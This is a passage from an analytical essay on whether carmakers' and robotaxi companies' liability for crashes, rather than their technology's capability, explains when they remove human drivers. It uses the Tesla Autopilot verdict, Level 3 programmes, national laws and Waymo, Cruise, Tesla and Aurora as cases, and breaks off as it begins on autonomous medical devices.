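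On 1 August 2025 the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo's injuries and $59 million for Benavides Leon's death. It found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own percentage, so Tesla owed $23.1 million to Angulo and $19.47 million to the Benavides estate, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the site CarComplaints. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla would pay alone. Tesla's total is $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million.

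McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so the court never ordered him to pay the other 67%, about $86 million. Hardly any private driver could pay that much. If McGee's settlement was smaller, the victims don't recover the difference.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented it, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Judge Beth Bloom denied the motion on 19 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

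Tesla filed notice of appeal on 16 March. In its report for that quarter, Tesla (2026) said it had recorded only an "immaterial accrual" for the case, which suggests that it did not expect to have to pay the full sum. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in July, asking the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's part of the compensation. Tesla had already argued for the same limit, and had also argued that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation.

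Tesla's share depends heavily on the outcome. The table compares what Tesla would pay with the $129 million of harm the jury found, assuming the compensation itself doesn't change.

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $242.57 million | 188% |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | $170.28 million | 132% |
| Punitive damages limited to the amount of compensation | $85.14 million | 66% |
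| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | 33% |
| Judgment for Tesla | nothing | 0% |

### The maker's share with a driver in the seat

If makers keep drivers in cars because drivers take the blame, a verdict like this one makes drivers less useful to them. In example (b) of the first section, the firm kept the operator because it bore only 10% of the losses with one aboard and all of them without. If that 10% rose to 33%, a trip would cost the firm $11.60 with the operator and $10 without, so it would remove the operator. At 188%, keeping the operator would cost the firm far more.

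That calculation assumes a car that is safer without a human driver, which the 2019 Model S was not. For a car that still needs its driver, the sensible response to the verdict is to fix what the jury objected to, by monitoring the driver with a camera and blocking the system on unsuitable roads. Tesla and the Chamber of Commerce predict that makers will instead drop useful safety features for fear of being sued when somebody misuses them. All of these responses are plausible, and they would differ in how long drivers have to keep watching. Tesla's robotaxi service started in June 2025, before the verdict, so the verdict can't have prompted the company's own attempt to do without drivers.

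A single verdict is also weak evidence about the average crash. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, whereas Benavides Leon was a bystander. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. If Tesla paid for a third of the harm in one crash out of ten and nothing in the other nine, all equally bad, its average share would be about 3%, and the driver would still shield it from nearly all liability.

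Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the real average, because Tesla settles most of these cases in private. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes a recent example, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across a California motorway in February 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury could hear the case. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Tesla has settled pending cases faster since the Florida verdict, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death. This is some evidence that Tesla's share has risen, since a company that expects to win has less reason to settle. Electrek puts plaintiffs' claims against Tesla at up to $14.5 billion, but that is a poor guide to what they will receive.

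### Audi's promise to pay

Two German makers said publicly that they would accept liability when the car was driving itself. The first was Audi, which unveiled its A8 saloon in 2017 with Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic. Thorsten Leonhardt, who led Audi's early development of automated driving, said at the launch that the company had accepted the liability risk when the system was "operated as intended", according to CarAdvice's *Audi to take full responsibility in event of autonomous vehicle crash*.

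Audi never switched the system on for customers. In Automotive News Europe's *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (2020), its head of technical development, Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, explained in April 2020 that international regulators in Geneva still hadn't agreed on type approval for Level 3, the official check a model must pass before it goes on sale. He added that the A8 was already well into its model life, with a facelift due the next year, which left too little time to adapt the system to rules that did not yet exist. Audi gave the same account in a statement in Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020) and said that approval was impossible "anywhere in the world".

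Neither explanation mentions the cost of accidents. SlashGear's *Audi Abandons Self-Driving Plans For Current Flagship* reports that Audi couldn't deliver on its commitment to assume liability because there was no legal framework. By Audi's account, it was willing to pay for accidents, but a regulator's veto stopped it from selling the system. This is evidence against liability as the main obstacle, but it is weaker because a promise to pay for accidents costs little when the system never runs.

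I would not take Audi's account as complete, is what a sceptical engineer might say, and the dates give some support.

In June 2020, two months after Rothenpieler's interview, the United Nations adopted the rule that made type approval possible. It took effect in January 2021. The revised A8 released later that year still had no Level 3 system, although Mercedes won approval for one that December. The claim about "anywhere in the world" also doesn't describe the United States well, where carmakers certify their own cars and need no type approval, though state traffic laws vary.

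Something besides approval must therefore have held Audi back, possibly cost, weak demand or the technology itself. It's impossible to tell from the public record which of these mattered, because Traffic Jam Pilot has no safety record from customer use. *Audi A8 won't bring Traffic Jam Pilot this generation* (2020) reports that Audi turned to improving its Level 2 systems instead.

### What Mercedes promised, and what it sells now

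Mercedes began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. That year, American car magazines reported Mercedes as saying that drivers would no longer be legally liable for the car once they switched Drive Pilot on. This became the best-known example of a carmaker accepting liability.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objected that the promise was much narrower than the headlines suggested. In his reading, Mercedes was agreeing to take responsibility for defects in its product, which the law already required, but not to take over the driver's duty to drive carefully.

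The difference between a negligence claim and a product liability claim matters most to the victim. Suppose a car driven by Drive Pilot hits a stationary motorcycle. If a person had been driving, the motorcyclist would only have to show that a careful driver would have seen the motorcycle and stopped. To win a product liability claim, the motorcyclist may have to prove that the software's design was defective. That requires expert witnesses and access to the maker's data, and can cost more than a modest injury claim is worth. Koopman wants the law to treat the computer as a driver with the ordinary duty of care, and to hold the maker responsible when it breaches that duty.

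The promise was also made in a remark to a magazine, which does not indemnify owners. To protect them reliably, it would have to be in the terms they accept when they subscribe to Drive Pilot, and cover claims by people outside the car even when nobody could prove a defect. Without such a term, Mercedes's share of the losses after the human operator is removed could be well below 100%, with victims and owners' insurers bearing the rest. Under the liability explanation, Mercedes would then have less reason to fear Level 3 than the headlines implied.

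Drive Pilot worked only in narrow conditions. Carscoops reported a top speed of 95 km/h on German motorways and 60 km/h in the United States, where a higher limit was awaiting approval. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had temporarily dropped the system. According to WardsAuto, the revised S-Class, Mercedes's flagship saloon, has a "Level 2++" system in the US instead. The industry uses this label for cars that can handle more situations by themselves but whose drivers must watch throughout. Mercedes says it is working on a new Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph.

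So Mercedes has asked drivers to start watching again. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to mounting costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers, which are plausible reasons. A system that lets drivers look away only in slow motorway traffic saves them little time, so *w* is small, and a Level 2 system that works on most roads may be worth more to them even though they have to watch it. The change also moves blame back to drivers, as the liability explanation would predict if Mercedes had found its promise too expensive. But the timing doesn't suggest fear of lawsuits, since Mercedes moved to Level 2 only months after a Florida jury had made Level 2 look riskier for makers.

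### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom has gone further than most countries in giving the driver legal protection. Its Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in the driving seat of an authorised car while the car drives itself. Prosecutors can't charge that person with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The protection ends if the car asks the person to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. The person remains responsible for things like insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

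Each authorised car must have a company responsible for it, which the Act calls an authorised self-driving entity. The company must show that it has the money and competence to keep the car safe and legal. The government can fine the company, order it to fix problems or withdraw the authorisation, and a company that hides safety information can be prosecuted. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself without being watched.

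The shift of liability to makers and developers described in the first section applies to prosecution and regulatory penalties, but damages work differently. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims, including the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. The maker's share of losses therefore depends on how often insurers sue and win. Strict product liability can cover a car's software because the car is a tangible product, so insurers should find it easier to recover money than victims of a chatbot would.

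The Act could still affect sales by changing buyers' willingness to pay. Few people would pay extra to watch a film on the way to work if they could go to prison for how the car drove itself. Protecting drivers from prosecution raises *w*, so it can hasten the removal of human drivers even if the maker's share of damages also rises slightly.

It is too early to tell whether this happens. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, and until the authorisation scheme opens, no maker can sell a car whose user has the protection. Once it opens, makers will get permission to sell at the same time as drivers get protection, because the same statute requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

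### Germany and Japan

Germany is a more informative case because it changed its rules for drivers before makers could get type approval. In 2017 it amended its traffic law to let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an approved system drives, as long as they stay ready to take over. Audi announced Traffic Jam Pilot after that reform, but nobody sold a Level 3 car in Germany for the next five years. Sales began only once makers could get type approval. An interview later published by Audi described Germany as clearly ahead of the rest of Europe on the law, and included a complaint that differing national rules would limit where such cars could go.

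German law still holds the car's registered keeper strictly liable to victims, whether a person or a computer was driving, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays first. Insurers can then pursue the maker if they can prove a defect. Japan likewise kept its rule that the person who runs the car for their own benefit is liable to people it injures. Japan's new traffic rules and approval rules took effect on the same day in April 2020, and Honda released the first approved Level 3 car in March 2021.

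Makers first sold Level 3 cars in Japan and Germany, where an insurer other than the maker's pays first after a crash. This fits the liability explanation, but Honda and Mercedes were also selling in their home countries, which had adopted the approval rules early. Mercedes later gave up Level 3 despite Germany's favourable rules; heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that the revised S-Class comes without it.

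No country has yet shown that relieving drivers of liability is enough by itself to put such cars on sale. Germany tried that first, but it led only to an announcement from Audi. Japan combined it with type approval, and Honda then offered 100 cars, available only on lease.

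## Robotaxis and driverless trucks

When a private car crashes, the carmaker can blame the customer who was driving. A robotaxi company runs its own cars and, during testing, usually employs the safety driver in each one, so it owes damages if that driver carelessly causes a crash. Removing the driver should therefore change a robotaxi company's share of losses much less than a private carmaker's. Several companies have made this decision years apart, under broadly similar American accident law.

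Robotaxis and driverless trucks run at Level 4 on the SAE scale, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions, such as within one city, and bring themselves to a safe stop if something fails.

| Company | First public service without a driver | Did a person return to the driver's seat? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Never | – | Sold its self-driving unit to Aurora |
| Waymo | 2020, Phoenix | No | 271 million driverless miles by June 2026 |
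| Cruise | 2022, San Francisco | Yes, after California suspended its permits | General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024 |
| Aurora (trucks) | 2025, Dallas to Houston | Yes, at a truck maker's request | Planned runs with nobody in the cab in 2026 |
| Tesla | January 2026, Austin | No | Cars without steering wheels since September 2026 |

### Uber's safety driver in Tempe

Uber never removed its safety drivers. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching. Each time it switched, it discarded the data on her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. It identified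 an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for another second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent needless stops.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to cover for such failures, but looked up only about a second before the crash. Vasquez's phone was streaming a talent show, but the defence said Vasquez was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another device. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it seldom reviewed the footage that would have shown whether the remaining person was watching the road.

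In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, who was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

For criminal punishment, this is close to a pure moral crumple zone, though Vasquez really had looked away. Uber still paid, settling with Herzberg's family within two weeks. There is no sign that Uber kept safety drivers to have someone to blame. Its software plainly needed them, and when Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car.

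### Waymo's record without drivers

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute that American car insurers fund.

Waymo says it judges whether its system is ready using a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. It could hardly have relied on crash statistics when it opened its service in Phoenix, because it had reported only about 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, and human drivers there have about one serious-injury crash per ten million miles. Public evidence that the system was capable came years after Waymo removed the drivers.

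That evidence is now very strong. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

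Waymo had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. The figures include crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo takes its crash count from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger car crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect where its cars drive most in each city, and raises the injury figure because nearly a third of human injury crashes are not reported to the police.

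Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so the first row could worsen slightly as reports arrive. A bigger concern is that Waymo did the analysis itself. IIHS separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is almost exactly Waymo's figure. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

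A company deciding whether to keep its safety driver should compare its car alone with its car plus a trained monitor, and neither study makes quite that comparison. An average motorist, who may be drunk or texting, is much easier to beat. Companies don't have to publish how many miles they drive with and without a person in the seat, so outsiders can't calculate the difference.

Waymo has had failures too. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. In Austin, the school district recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses at least 25 times during the 2025–26 school year, some of them after a software recall meant to fix the problem. Waymo kept changing the software and did not put drivers back in the cars.

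### Why Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), offered paid driverless rides in San Francisco before Waymo did. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, approved Cruise's service on 2 June 2022, six months before Waymo applied. TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE* lists conditions including a fleet of 30 cars, a speed limit of 30 mph and service only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

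On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day but never mentioned the dragging. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection and had not described what it showed. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, including in states that had not ordered it to.

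Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel. That December, GM stopped funding the company, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Damages had little to do with Cruise's collapse. The injured pedestrian received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, and the utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, while GM lost more than $10 billion on the company over eight years. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* gives these figures and blames the collapse on Cruise's lack of candour with the DMV. A safety engineer might add the software's failure to notice a person under the car, and the DMV's own reasons included both. A regulator's veto put the drivers back, after an accident that revealed a real fault in the technology.

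### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in a front seat of every car. That October, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that the company was being very cautious and expected to remove the monitors in much of the city by the end of the year. Tesla gave its first public rides without monitors on 22 January 2026, in what its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). In June 2026 it extended these rides to the whole metropolitan area (Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026)).

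By August the monitors seemed to be gone. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that a crowdsourced project had logged 170 rides in two weeks, all without a monitor. The project counts only the rides its users record, and its creator had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team, but riders' posts on social media also described rides without monitors.

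On 3 September Tesla put its Cybercab into service. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards. Tesla can't easily put a driver back in a Cybercab, so building one commits the company to driverless operation more firmly than removing the driver from an ordinary car does.

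Tesla's crash data are harder to judge than Waymo's. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Elluswamy told investors in July that the driverless cars had gone more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Tesla did not define "notable". In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) counted 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026 in Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Monitors were aboard in 19 of the crashes. The other 24 involved driverless cars, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

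Motorhead concludes that the service is getting more dangerous, but also gives the driverless mileage as nearly 2 million by the end of September. If that and Tesla's July figure are both right, mileage grew about fivefold while total driverless crashes less than tripled, so the crash rate per mile fell, though it was still about one per 80,000 miles. Tesla says in its marketing that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, but many of the crashes it must report to NHTSA are bumps that a person might never report.

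Injuries would be a better measure, but there are too few to use. Motorhead reports one driverless crash that put somebody in hospital. If that was the only injury crash, Tesla's rate was about 0.5 per million miles, close to Waymo's 0.67, but a single event is compatible with any rate up to 2.8. The Cybercab has also had too few injury crashes to judge. It crashed eight times in its first two months (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026)). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the four crashes in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less. Both injury crashes occurred in tests at higher speeds with a driver aboard. In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

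Tesla has become somewhat more open about its robotaxi crashes. For about a year it was the only company to black out the descriptions in its crash reports, but in May 2026 it released all 17. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* found that Tesla's system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Tesla has not said how its robotaxis are insured. Texas requires the same insurance for them as for ride-hailing drivers, $1 million per accident during a ride, but this legal minimum doesn't show who would pay for a larger loss.

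Waymo and Tesla are the clearest comparison in this section because both operate in Austin under the same state law. Waymo, which had far more evidence of capability, was operating without drivers there more than a year before Tesla removed its first monitors. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reports that Texas's first register, published in May 2026, listed 577 vehicles for Waymo and 42 for Tesla. Liability law can't explain why Waymo went first, since each company would have paid for a monitor's carelessness and each was the obvious defendant once the monitor was gone.

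### The observer in Aurora's trucks

Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit in 2021, announced on 1 May 2025 that its trucks were hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. About two weeks later its chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that the truck maker PACCAR had asked for a person in the driver's seat because of certain prototype parts in the truck. Aurora agreed, though it said it didn't need the person for safety. An observer who had been riding in the back on some trips moved to the front. Aurora's system still did all the driving, including pulling over if something went wrong.

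A person returned to the driver's seat although the driving system had not changed and there had been no accident beforehand. This could be evidence that liability influenced the decision. PACCAR earns the price of a truck, but if a driverless one killed somebody, it would be a rich defendant in the lawsuit. With an attentive driver aboard, most of the blame would fall on others.

There are two problems with reading the episode that way. First, the reason PACCAR gave concerned its own parts, which is a matter of capability, and neither company mentioned lawsuits or published the contract between them. Second, the observer was not supposed to drive, and a person with no duty to intervene is hard to blame. PACCAR may simply have wanted someone there while it finished testing the parts.

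Aurora later said that it would start running trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer in the second quarter of 2026. If one manufacturer's trucks carry an observer and the other's don't, though both use the same driving system on the same roads, the cause must lie with the manufacturers. It could still be either the trucks' parts or the manufacturers' legal concerns.

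### Permits in California and Texas

California requires companies to remove human operators in stages. Under rules announced on 28 April, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The company must also submit a safety case, and Covington (2026) expects stricter reporting and enforcement.

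Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car no safer than an average driver would have an 83% chance of completing the required 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides who may charge passengers, and its approval can take months. Waymo submitted a request in January 2026, supplemented it in May, and received approval on 14 August (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). In September, a commissioner proposed new rules for robotaxi services in the commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026).

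Texas requires much less. Since 28 May 2026 a company has needed state authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially, but the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes a process based on the company's own statements. The company states that its vehicles have insurance and a recording device, comply with federal standards, and can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. It also gives the state police a plan for emergency crews. Authorization is free and does not expire, and the department has to approve the form once it is complete.

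The department can suspend an authorization if a vehicle's operation has caused or is likely to cause serious injury. It must first give the company time to fix the problem. If the company appeals and the state fails to hold a hearing within 60 days, the authorization comes back automatically.

Tesla's robotaxis run with no human operator on board in Texas, but its cars have human drivers in California, where it has only a charter permit, the kind a limousine company holds. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* quotes a commission official who said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state. The company and its technology are much the same in both states, so permits are the natural explanation for the difference. But California's permits also test capability, and Waymo has passed that test.

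Until April 2026, California banned driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,001 pounds, however well they drove. Insurance Journal notes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off the road. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had campaigned for the bill. Even after the union lost, companies could not remove drivers from heavy trucks until the regulator allowed it.

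### When a remote assistant makes the mistake

A car with an empty driver's seat may still have a person helping it remotely. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Yoshida, with Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin, distinguishes three remote roles. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it gets stuck, for example by confirming that an object in the road is an empty bag, but the car does the driving. A remote monitor watches for trouble.

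Waymo says that it uses remote assistants, some of them in the Philippines, and that the car always remains in charge of driving. Tesla uses remote drivers. Electrek (2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which a remote driver took over a stuck car, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Another remote driver hit a construction barricade in January 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that both cars still had monitors on board. Motorhead counts five crashes of Tesla cars under remote control by September 2026, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. It found no crashes involving a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox.

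Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote staff step in or how many cars each one covers. If each car had its own remote operator watching continuously, Tesla would have moved its operators to an office without removing them.

Remote staff also complicate the question of who pays. Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Mercedes's promise, argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that companies want as many claims as possible to fall under product liability, because victims find product liability harder to prove than negligence.

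Koopman imagines a tram driver who runs a red light, then changes the driver's job step by step. First the driver moves to an office, with a video feed and pedals. Then two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals. Then software does most of the driving and prompts the person only when it cannot determine whether a light is red. Finally the company changes the job title from "operator" to "assistant" and says that the software makes every driving decision. A person who wrongly presses "go" still sends the tram through a red light, but the company can now say that no human was driving.

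In January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote worker gave it the wrong command, and a moped rider fell while reacting to the car. Federal investigators have since described a case in which a remote worker contributed to a car's failure to stop for a school bus.

A company can be negligent in how it trains its remote staff or in deciding to deploy a car at all, so Koopman goes too far in treating companies as immune from negligence claims. Gallun also notes that an employer is traditionally liable for its employees' mistakes. But liability is uncertain and varies by state. Alabama treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its driver, so ordinary negligence law applies. Texas treats the automated system as the operator, which in Gallun's view removes the usual claim against a driver and leaves victims with claims about the product or the business.

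If Koopman is right, removing the safety driver lowers a company's share of losses, so liability encourages removal before the machine is ready. Texas has some of the conditions for this. Its old law treated the owner of the driving system as the operator, though only for traffic offences. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the new law makes the system itself the operator and sends traffic tickets to the company that holds the authorization. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, and Tesla began removing its monitors less than five months later. But Tesla had been promising driverless taxis for years, and Waymo had already removed its drivers in Austin under the old law, so the timing is at most weak evidence that the new law influenced Tesla's decision.

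### Does accepting liability show that a machine is safe?

Andrew Miller, who writes Changing Lanes, thinks liability should decide which companies may remove their drivers. Outsiders can't easily inspect a driving system, but its maker knows how good it is. A company with a safe system will agree to pay for its accidents because there will be few of them, while a company with a bad system will refuse. Miller therefore wants every state to grant permits only to companies that accept all liability for incidents that happen while their system is in control. The company could recover money from its suppliers afterwards, but an injured person would have to deal with only one defendant.

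Miller's model company is Waymo, which accepts responsibility as the legal operator in every city, even where Uber manages the fleet. By contrast, Tesla's manual makes the owner responsible at all times, and Mercedes's American subscription terms disclaim both negligence and product claims. Those documents concern private cars, though, so they are little evidence of what Tesla would pay after a robotaxi crash. Waymo also gives up less than it seems to by accepting responsibility. A crash victim would sue it anyway, because it built the system, runs the service and has nobody in the driver's seat.

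Accepting liability does cost less as the machine improves. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. But accepting liability is a weaker signal of safety than Miller suggests. Suppose an injury crash costs $100,000 on average and a robotaxi earns 50 cents a mile before paying for accidents (both numbers are invented). Accepting full liability would cost Waymo about 7 cents a mile. A company whose cars were no safer than average human drivers would pay 38 cents and would still accept. Only a company with more than five injury crashes per million miles would refuse, and one willing to lose money for market share might accept even then.

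A promise to pay also depends on whether the company making it can afford to keep it. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi*, Tesla's authorization in Texas belongs to a separate company, Tesla Robotaxi, LLC, and covered 314 vehicles on 1 September 2026. That is an ordinary way to organise a business, and victims could still sue Tesla itself over a defect. But if a permit required only the subsidiary to accept liability, its promise would be worth no more than its assets and insurance. Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, found 38 states whose laws address insurance coverage for driverless vehicles, but Miller knows of no state that requires a company to accept liability.

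The main objection that Miller considers comes from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, who warned in 2012 that liability could keep driverless cars off the road even if they were safer. Suppose a carmaker pays for 2% of the losses from crashes today. If driverless technology cuts total losses by four-fifths but leaves the carmaker paying for all that remain, its bill rises tenfold. The effect could be worst for small companies that can't find affordable insurance, which would leave the market to the largest ones.

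Miller replies first that experts in 1993 expected aids such as adaptive cruise control to be uninsurable without legal limits on damages, and that 25 years of sales proved them wrong. This precedent is weak because a car with adaptive cruise control still has a driver to blame. Miller's second and better reply is that insurers can price liability that a company accepts in advance, whereas nobody can plan for a jury award like the $243 million against Tesla. Even so, Miller's permit condition would not stop a jury from awarding punitive damages, and Miller concedes that $200 million in such damages could put a small company out of business.

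A robotaxi company is also better placed to pay for accidents than the carmaker in Marchant and Lindor's warning. It collects a fare for every ride, and part of an ordinary taxi fare already pays for insurance. If its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, it can cover all their accidents and still spend less on them than its human competitors.

If, as Miller argues, good machines lead companies both to accept liability and to remove drivers, the two will go together even if neither causes the other. Waymo accepted liability and removed its drivers early, while Tesla has said much less about who pays and removed its monitors late. This pattern seems to support the liability explanation, but capability could also have produced it.

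The strong claim, that liability predicts removal better than capability does, could even be true because companies know more about their machines than they publish. Their willingness to pay for crashes might therefore predict removal better than public crash data can. That would help a forecaster, but it would not mean that changing the law would change the date of removal.

Testing whether liability has an effect of its own requires imposing it on companies that did not choose it. Miller saw a chance to do this in Texas, where the DMV could add a liability condition by rule. The DMV authorized Tesla on 14 May with no expiry date and no such condition. Miller had expected the DMV's decision on renewing Tesla's permit in August 2026 to be the most informative event of the year, but the permit due to expire that month was a ride-hailing licence from a different agency, as CBT News reported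 when Tesla received it. If Texas did add a liability condition and Tesla put its monitors back without changing the software, that would be evidence that liability has its own effect.

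## Medical devices that diagnose or prescribe without a doctor

A robotaxi company gives up little by accepting liability, because anyone its car injures would sue it anyway. Medical software makers have more to lose, because in the United States the doctor who signs a diagnosis is usually liable for it, even if software suggested it. A maker that removes the doctor loses that protection. One company removed the doctor in 2018 and promised to pay for its software's mistakes. Its sales since then give some idea of whether accepting liability is enough to make software that works without a doctor widely used.

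### The eye test that no doctor reads

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness but is treatable if caught early. A staff member at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks that the photographs are sharp and show the right area, and a second checks for signs of disease, such as tiny bleeds. The clinic then gets a result that means either "refer to a specialist" or "test again later".

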